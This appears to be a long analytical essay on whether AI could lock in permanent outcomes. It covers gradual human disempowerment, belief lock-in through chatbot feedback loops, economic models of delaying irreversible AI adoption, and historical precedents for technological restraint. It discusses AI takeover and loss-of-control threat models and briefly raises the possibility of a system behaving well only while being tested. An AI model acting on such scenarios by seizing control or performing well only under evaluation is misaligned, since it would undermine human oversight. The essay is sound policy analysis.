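People might also lose control permanently without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and shop, but mainly because these systems can't run without people. Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Even an ideology that harms its followers needs enough of them alive to spread it.

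AI could end companies' and countries' dependence on people even if every system did exactly what its owner asked, because those that went on relying on people would lose out to rivals that didn't. *Water Above the Ocean* warns that governments would then have less reason to treat their citizens well, especially if most tax revenue came from AI companies.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think either could become irreversible, because strikes, boycotts and revolts work only when someone needs the people who take part.

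Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to keep markets in check, and on voters to keep governments in check, may only move the problem from the market to the state. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the market but also makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their work.

Their best evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often answer less to their citizens. Norway is a partial exception. It earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on taxing its people's work. But Norway still needs people to run its offices and its army, so it isn't evidence of what would happen in a state that didn't.

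The scenario also requires AI to keep improving without interruption until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stopped while companies and states still needed many people, those people would keep some of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues don't treat the outcome as inevitable. They write that people can still intervene, for instance by limiting what AI systems may own or decide, although nobody yet has a plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

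### Feedback between models and users

Beliefs might also become locked in. Language models learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lock in false beliefs, and tests the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and real conversations.

In the mathematical model, suppose that 100 people and one chatbot are trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new, imprecise measurements and tells the chatbot what they now believe. The chatbot combines all the answers and reports back. People take its report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said, so they count their own evidence twice and then pass the result on again. If the chatbot gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁ and each person gives the chatbot's a weight of λ₂, the group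 never settles on the truth when

100 × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group's confidence grows by about 10% per round on average. New measurements accumulate much more slowly, so the earliest ones, including their errors, end up determining nearly all of what the group believes. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the echo dies away and the group finds the truth.

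The proof shows that the group misses the truth, but not by how much, and the average of a hundred people's early measurements could be quite close. The result may therefore be less alarming than it sounds, even though a weight of 0.11 is very little trust. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns from other sources. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both could work against lock-in.

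In the simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played members of the public, and another played an authority they consulted. They discussed four contentious claims from an internet forum, such as that population decline is good for future generations. Their opinions on every topic ended up near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the same model played every part, and the researchers' instructions set how much each participant trusted the authority. The simulation therefore illustrates how lock-in could happen but is poor evidence of how real people would behave.

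The real data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages were. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The results for updates were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

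Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. Something else could have changed on the same dates. The messages also show only what people wrote about, not what they believed, so people who raised a narrower range of moral questions may still have disagreed about them as much as before.

### Permanent but not extreme

Even if AI makes some outcome permanent, that outcome could be mediocre. In "No Easy Eutopia", part of Forethought's *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are happy and free, and war has ended. They argue that even this world could fall far short of the best one people could achieve, for example if its people mistreated digital minds.

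One suggestion is to think of a future's value as several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each score 0.9 out of 1, the future is worth 0.59. If one of the five drops to 0.1, the future is worth only 0.07. On this view, few futures come close to the best one, and most lie between the best and extinction.

That is an objection to the either/or framing, but a low score on this scale can be misleading. As *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, our own world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet it would be far from barren. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, doubts paradise simply because everything so far has had flaws. The internet, for example, spread malware as well as knowledge. His argument is a good reason to expect disappointment, but it doesn't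 make extinction less likely.

Defenders of the two-outcome picture can reply that the important division is between futures that people can still improve and futures that they can't. That division is reasonable, but it differs from the one between doom and paradise, because a mediocre future could also be permanent. If both extremes in the three-state model are permanent and the middle state has a 3% chance each year of becoming permanent too, the eventual probabilities are one half for a lasting mediocre world, one third for the good state and one sixth for catastrophe.

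Power might also stay divided, so that no single ruler or AI system could impose its aims on everyone. MacAskill thinks one country or alliance would probably come to dominate, but he argues that even divided power could become permanent. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each country could keep what it had indefinitely. Countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty that none of them could later break. New weapons have always overcome such defensive advantages, as cannon did with castles, but MacAskill argues that new weapons will stop appearing once people have invented everything important. If he is right, the world could have a permanent mixture of good and bad governments.

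MacAskill thinks that permanent effects are fairly likely, and likely soon, but his estimate is more moderate than the slogans about AI. He expects the variance in how good the future could be, a measure of how uncertain it is, to shrink by about a third this century, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take decades to adopt new tools, which is a strong objection to the idea that everything will be settled soon. The objection is weaker against Bostrom's scenario, in which one developer gains control before most companies have adopted AI, and against gradual disempowerment, which needs no sudden change. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom mentions Jared Diamond's term "creeping normalcy" for a decline that people accept because each step is small, though they would have resisted the same change all at once.

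But slow change can also be measured as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of economic output that goes to wages, the share that AI produces, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. If people were gradually losing influence over the economy, those figures should show it years before the loss became irreversible.

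## Models of when to adopt a technology that cannot be withdrawn

A government that can't reverse a decision later has a reason to delay it, even if the project looks worthwhile today. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed this for decisions about developing wild land. People can leave a valley wild this year and still flood it for a reservoir next year, but they can't get a flooded valley back. If they may learn by next year how much the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

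Economists call this extra value "option value", or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on people disliking risk. The OECD explains that this value exists only if the consequences are uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

### A two-period example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and still in use in the second period, that period brings a net loss of 40 instead. Early users discover any harm just before the second period begins.

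If they can then withdraw the technology, adopting it now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 17 on average. Waiting is worth 7 at most, so there is no reason to wait. If they can't withdraw it, the best choice depends on how people learn about the harm:

| If nobody can withdraw the technology | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the harm | 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Only use reveals the harm | 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 | 0 |

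In the first row, adoption has a positive value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is still better. In the second row, people who wait learn nothing. Adopting in the second period would then be worth 7 − 12 = −5 on average, so they would never adopt.

Research during the delay must also be reliable. If it detects a harmful technology with probability r and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 12r − 5, which is more than 5 only if r is above 5/6.

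Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 model assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. People disagree about whether this assumption holds for AI. Some expect to learn whether a system is safe by delaying it and doing research, while others expect to learn mainly by deploying it.

The value of a small trial depends on how likely it is to reveal the harm. If using the technology in a tenth of the economy always revealed the harm, a trial would be worth 1 + 7 − 1.2 = 6.8, nearly as much as waiting for perfect research. But if a trial of that size revealed the harm only one time in ten, it would be worth 0.5, because finding no harm would be too little evidence to justify expanding use. Drug trials have this problem with rare side effects. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000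 has only about a 26% chance of appearing even once among 3,000 volunteers.

### Learning by waiting or by use

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume independent learning. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they clearly harmed students' learning.

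In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming at all. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors using the technology are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times what those sectors produce with it. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, and after 20 years the 20% has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is therefore to start very slowly and speed up later. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have adopted the technology:

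| Years | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |

The old technology grows 2% a year in both columns. After the first couple of decades, the better technology should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

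Private companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order if the uses that are worst for society don't harm the companies. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing its use, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous sectors.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, and the harm begins in the first period. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 10 per period, a harmful technology also does damage of 40 per period, and there is no discounting. If people can withdraw AI, they should adopt it fully as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Above 25% they expect to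 lose in the first period, but they learn whether AI is harmful and can withdraw it in the second if it is.

In Gans's model, partial adoption is often best when a technology can't be withdrawn. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below about 14%. At 20%, it is best to start by adopting the technology in two thirds of the economy, and at 25%, in half. So irreversibility is still a reason for caution, even when using a technology is the only way to learn about it.

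The better assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can test before release whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but they can hardly learn in a laboratory what ten years of chatbots will do to schoolchildren. Learning by use does not help with a harm like extinction, because the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. A company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives society a better worst-case result than an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose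 if it ran the technology itself. Because the company is keener than society to scale up, it will stay below the cap only if it has a good reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning more, and then society benefits from the delay too.

This result is attractive because the regulator needn't know what the company knows. But Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They also judge with hindsight that the 2023 call for a six-month pause was premature, because more powerful systems have done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. Such an outcome is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking, since scaling up would have gone well nine times out of ten even if it had carried a 10% chance of disaster.

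Acemoglu and Lensman treat the use of a technology as irreversible, whereas the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), also by Koh and Sanguanmoo, treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves learning out and asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. When γ is 2, Jones's assumptions give

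well-being = 7 − 1/c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and death counts as zero. Life today is worth 6 on this scale, and life with infinite wealth is worth 7. Risking the 6 to gain at most 1 is seldom attractive.

In Jones's simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use it at all, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says both risk figures are made up, so the useful finding is how much the answer changes between them.

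A second model has a single risk, which people take at the moment they adopt AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but a longer life justifies a large one, because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

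Jones points out that the model in *The AI Dilemma* leaves out the possibility of delaying AI while researchers make it safer. Houlden's extension of the model adds pauses. A correction to the extension's code in August 2025 showed that its original results had missed some cases where a pause is best. Using a later model, Jones (2025) found in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

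### The people who die during a delay

Delaying AI also does irreversible harm if AI could have saved some of the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. In the two-period example, waiting beats adopting now by only 2, so adopting now is better if the deaths it would prevent outweigh that difference.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

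Bostrom then allows for delay, during which safety research steadily reduces the risk. In the simplest version, people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%. If research halves it every year, they should wait until it is about 3.4%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that means waiting about nine years in the first case and four in the second. Slow progress thus leads people to accept more danger, because each further year of waiting buys less safety while just as many people die.

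Bostrom expects the fastest progress to come just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, with the length depending on test results. This is a compromise between learning in the laboratory and learning by use, but it works only if developers can study the system safely and it doesn't behave well merely because they are testing it.

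Critics object most strongly to which people and which interests Bostrom counts. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than their wishes. Haggstrom thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

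In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit and others added that people want their children to survive and the world to go on. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, not giving his all-things-considered view, and that governments give future generations little weight anyway. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the 97% figure isn't enough to decide what anyone should do.

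Counting future people changes the result greatly. If humanity could last another million years, a ten-year delay takes up only 0.001% of that time, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would justify the delay. Bostrom himself made a similar argument in 2003. Jones found that giving the future more weight can instead raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because future people would also live longer. But in his model they get those longer lives only if people adopt AI now. If adoption can wait, nearly all of them would live longer anyway.

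Other commenters asked about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would lower the acceptable risk. They also suggested other ways to save lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait reasonable, though he noted that this progress has been slow.

Bostrom also warns that a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military programmes. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent, and people would lose the benefits of AI. He concludes that his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

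### Rivals and disputed probabilities

Nearly all these models assume a single decision-maker, or a regulator who can control every company. If a rival in the two-period example adopts the technology anyway and its harm falls on everyone, waiting is worth 7 − 12 = −5, while adopting is still worth 5. Waiting then has no option value, and the race between developers determines the outcome.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish rivals who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because such rivals may launch as soon as the risk is acceptable to them. People's interests differ even without rivalry. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young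 and comfortable.

The probability of harm is also unsettled. If waiting reveals the harm in the two-period example, waiting is better only when the chance of harm is above 25%, so a government that raises its estimate from 20% to 30% should wait instead of adopting the technology at once. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk to allow for lesser disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues brought together forecasters who still disagreed widely after weeks of argument.

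How much people learn before release may be easier to measure. Researchers could list the harms that AI products have caused and check what share the developers' tests had found before release. A share well below five sixths would weaken the case for waiting in the two-period example, though a high share for ordinary products might not carry over to superintelligence.

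## Technologies that were slowed, stopped or abandoned

Delaying a technology is useful only if people can make everyone wait. Scientists, parliaments and large groups of countries have tried to stop or slow technologies, some before anyone had used them and others after decades of use. Several of these restraints have lasted, but others failed, and one government secretly broke a treaty for more than fifteen years.

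### Restraint before wide use

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. The history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Janet Mertz, a student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course in 1971 about her next experiment. She planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the work stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but gave up the plan that winter.

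Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer grew recombinant DNA in bacteria in 1973. In July 1974, Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the voluntary pause was "universally observed".

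The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* recommended that most of the work resume behind barriers, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. It deferred a few experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous germs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued rules in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them.

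The rules for recombinant DNA research started strict and loosened with experience, much like the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the December 1978 revision suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. By 1982, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes, laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe.

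Compliance was good but imperfect, and commercial interests soon complicated it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, although both men had signed Berg's letter. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results after learning of the breach, and destroyed them only later.

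So experts can pause research because of a danger that nobody has observed. But these experts paused only some kinds of research for a few months, and most of them depended on the same funder. Stopping for ten years, or after companies had built their businesses on the technique, would have been much harder.

Human reproductive cloning has remained widely banned, despite the lack of a binding global treaty. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty in 2001, but governments couldn't agree on whether it should also cover cloned embryos for medical research. In 2005 they settled for an ambiguous, non-binding declaration, adopted by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.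 A later attempt at UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, also produced no treaty.

Even so, nobody had produced a cloned human by 2021, according to *Human artificial oocytes from patients' somatic cells*, although researchers had made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. One likely reason is that cloning works badly. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* gives live-birth rates of only 1 to 3% for most mammals, and many of the clones have abnormalities. Infertile couples also have better options. People have therefore never had a strong reason to break the bans, and the bans might not last if cloning became safe and cheap.

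Editing the genes of an embryo became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science* (2017) points out that scientists responded much as they had in 1974, with private discussions leading to a published call for a ban on some uses and then to a large conference. But in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year.

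Chinese guidelines already prohibited starting a pregnancy with gene-edited embryos, but they carried no serious penalty, and outsiders learned of He Jiankui's experiment only after twins were born. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China then made such work a crime. In the following years, no one else announced a similar birth. The norm may have deterred others, but it did not stop the first person determined to ignore it. The children will carry the genetic changes all their lives and could pass them on.

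### An airliner, a weapon and a crop

In March 1971 the US Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding the supersonic airliner that Boeing was building. Opponents objected to the cost and the sonic booms, and some feared damage to the ozone layer. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only their own national airlines bought it, so Congress probably gave up little of commercial value. Passengers could still cross the ocean in ordinary jets.

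In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over its land. In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed to allow such flights if their booms are relatively quiet, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026). The proposal (FAA, 2026) follows a presidential order to repeal the "outdated" prohibition. The ban was still in force in late August, according to a later note from DLA Piper (2026). *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the president has also ordered the agency to finish its noise standards for new supersonic aircraft by mid-2027. The 53-year-old ban may thus end soon, partly because engineers have learned to reduce the noise of the booms that justified it.

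Governments restricted blinding lasers only after the first weapons existed. By 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering a portable laser that could damage soldiers' eyes from far away, and the American army was developing its own. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against such weapons. In October 1995, governments agreed to a treaty banning lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States cancelled its system at about the same time.

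The treaty banning blinding laser weapons has no inspectors. It allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily and lasers that guide other weapons, which may blind someone by accident. Yet no army is known to have adopted blinding as a regular tactic. Armies gave up little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy can usually shoot instead. The treaty is therefore a good example of restraint without verification, but a poor guide to how states would treat weapons that would decide a war.

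European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops shows that a rich region can turn down a profitable technology for decades. European governments approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Consumers distrusted the crops, and the recent mad cow scandal had damaged confidence in food regulators. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. Approvals had resumed by then, but in 2015 the European Union (EU) allowed its members to opt out of growing approved crops, and more than half did. EU farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize that is most common in Spain.

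Laboratories can detect modified genes, so compliance is easy to check, and farmers can plant ordinary varieties instead. The EU restrained the cultivation of GM crops much more than their use. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the technology kept developing elsewhere. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to exempt many plants made by newer gene-editing methods from most of the rules. Dafoe's argument that competition forces countries to adopt useful technologies may still hold, but competitive pressure was weak in this case because a somewhat better maize harvest doesn't make a country much richer or safer.

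### Giving up something already in wide use

Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive for petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the late 1920s. CFCs don't burn or poison people, so they made excellent coolants for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise high into the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

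Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it only required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As the evidence grew, governments tightened it into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996 and elsewhere in 2010. Countries that joined restricted trade in these chemicals with those that didn't, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

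Outsiders can check compliance by measuring the air. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, began to rise unexpectedly after 2012, and scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again by 2019, after the discovery became public. People still knew how to make and use CFC-11 after the ban, and the factories involved chose it because it was cheaper for making foam.

The damage is taking much longer to undo than the treaty took to negotiate, because some CFCs stay in the air for about a century. A 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after governments signed the treaty. Some of the substitutes were also powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce.

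In 2002 a German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, when they supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. It changed course within months, after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023. Light-water reactors had beaten other designs partly through an early lead, but their dominance didn't stop parliament from ending nuclear power altogether.

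Wind and solar power replaced much of the electricity lost when Germany closed its nuclear plants, but for some time coal and gas did too. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimate that the closures cost €3 to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their estimate leaves out some benefits, such as a lower risk of a major accident, but it suggests that people can abandon a technology even when the alternative is more harmful and the change hurts them considerably. Germany would now find it hard to go back, because companies are dismantling the plants and many of the specialists have left.

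Tokugawa Japan is often cited as another society that abandoned a technology, but its shoguns restricted who could make and own guns and never abolished them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan, which had used firearms on a large scale in the sixteenth century, gave them up and went back to the sword. Historians of Japan have challenged much of this account. Regional lords kept stocks of guns, and samurai went on studying marksmanship. Farmers used large numbers of guns to drive wild boar and deer from their fields, and David Howell has described the village gun of the period as a farm tool.

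Japan had very little war for more than two centuries after a rebellion ended in 1638. This long peace explains the decline of guns in battle better than a decision to give them up does. The case is still relevant to Dafoe's argument, since Japanese weapons fell behind Europe's during that time. However, it is much better evidence that people neglect weapons in peacetime than that a government can suppress a useful one.

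### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries could have them by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast. Arms control is often credited for this, but the forecast doesn't show what would have happened without it. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and his estimate assumed that governments would fail to act. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb may also never have wanted one very much. Still, several governments started work and then stopped, including Sweden, which gave up an advanced programme in the 1960s.

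Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without the bomb promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested a bomb promised to work towards disarmament. Making the uranium or plutonium for a bomb requires large plants and leaves traces, which gives inspectors evidence to look for. The United States also promised to defend its allies, which partly substituted for having their own bombs. When South Korea and Taiwan worked towards a bomb in the 1970s, the United States pressed them hard to stop.

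South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had made six by the end of the 1980s. By then the war in Angola was ending, and F. W. de Klerk's government was preparing to negotiate an end to white minority rule. South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Inspectors compared its production records with the uranium it still had. South Africa kept that uranium, and its engineers still knew how to build a bomb, so remaining without nuclear weapons was a continuing choice.

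The treaty has also failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq pursued a secret programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea joined in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five original nuclear powers has disarmed. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

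No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that may owe something to luck. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Decades without nuclear war are compatible with a very dangerous level of risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one.

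### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It came into force in 1975, a month after Asilomar. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call it a remarkable achievement because 188 states have joined and there is no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. They conclude that the convention's limits have kept people safe from biological warfare, but acknowledge that it has no provisions for verification.

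The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research, employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the real cause, but learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

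Biological weapons programmes are much easier to hide than a uranium plant, because a factory that makes weapons can look very like one that makes vaccines. Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating, but the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969 and kept to the ban, which the Soviet Union exploited. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence that the Biological Weapons Convention works than Imperiale and Casadevall suggest, because governments have also avoided these weapons for fear that infections would be hard to control and could spread to their own soldiers.

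### Studies that compare cases

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines these temptations as cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases: nuclear power, geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

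AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring $1 to $10 trillion a year in benefits and cost a thousandth as much. Challenge trials might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Even so, researchers and companies mostly held back because colleagues, ethics boards and regulators disapproved. Regulators can expect blame for approving something harmful, but they get little credit for approving something good and seldom suffer for rejecting it.

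Limits on using a technology can also slow its development. Nuclear plants were becoming cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition reduced construction around 1970. Arthur's increasing returns then worked in reverse, because companies had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, and the high cost became another reason not to build.

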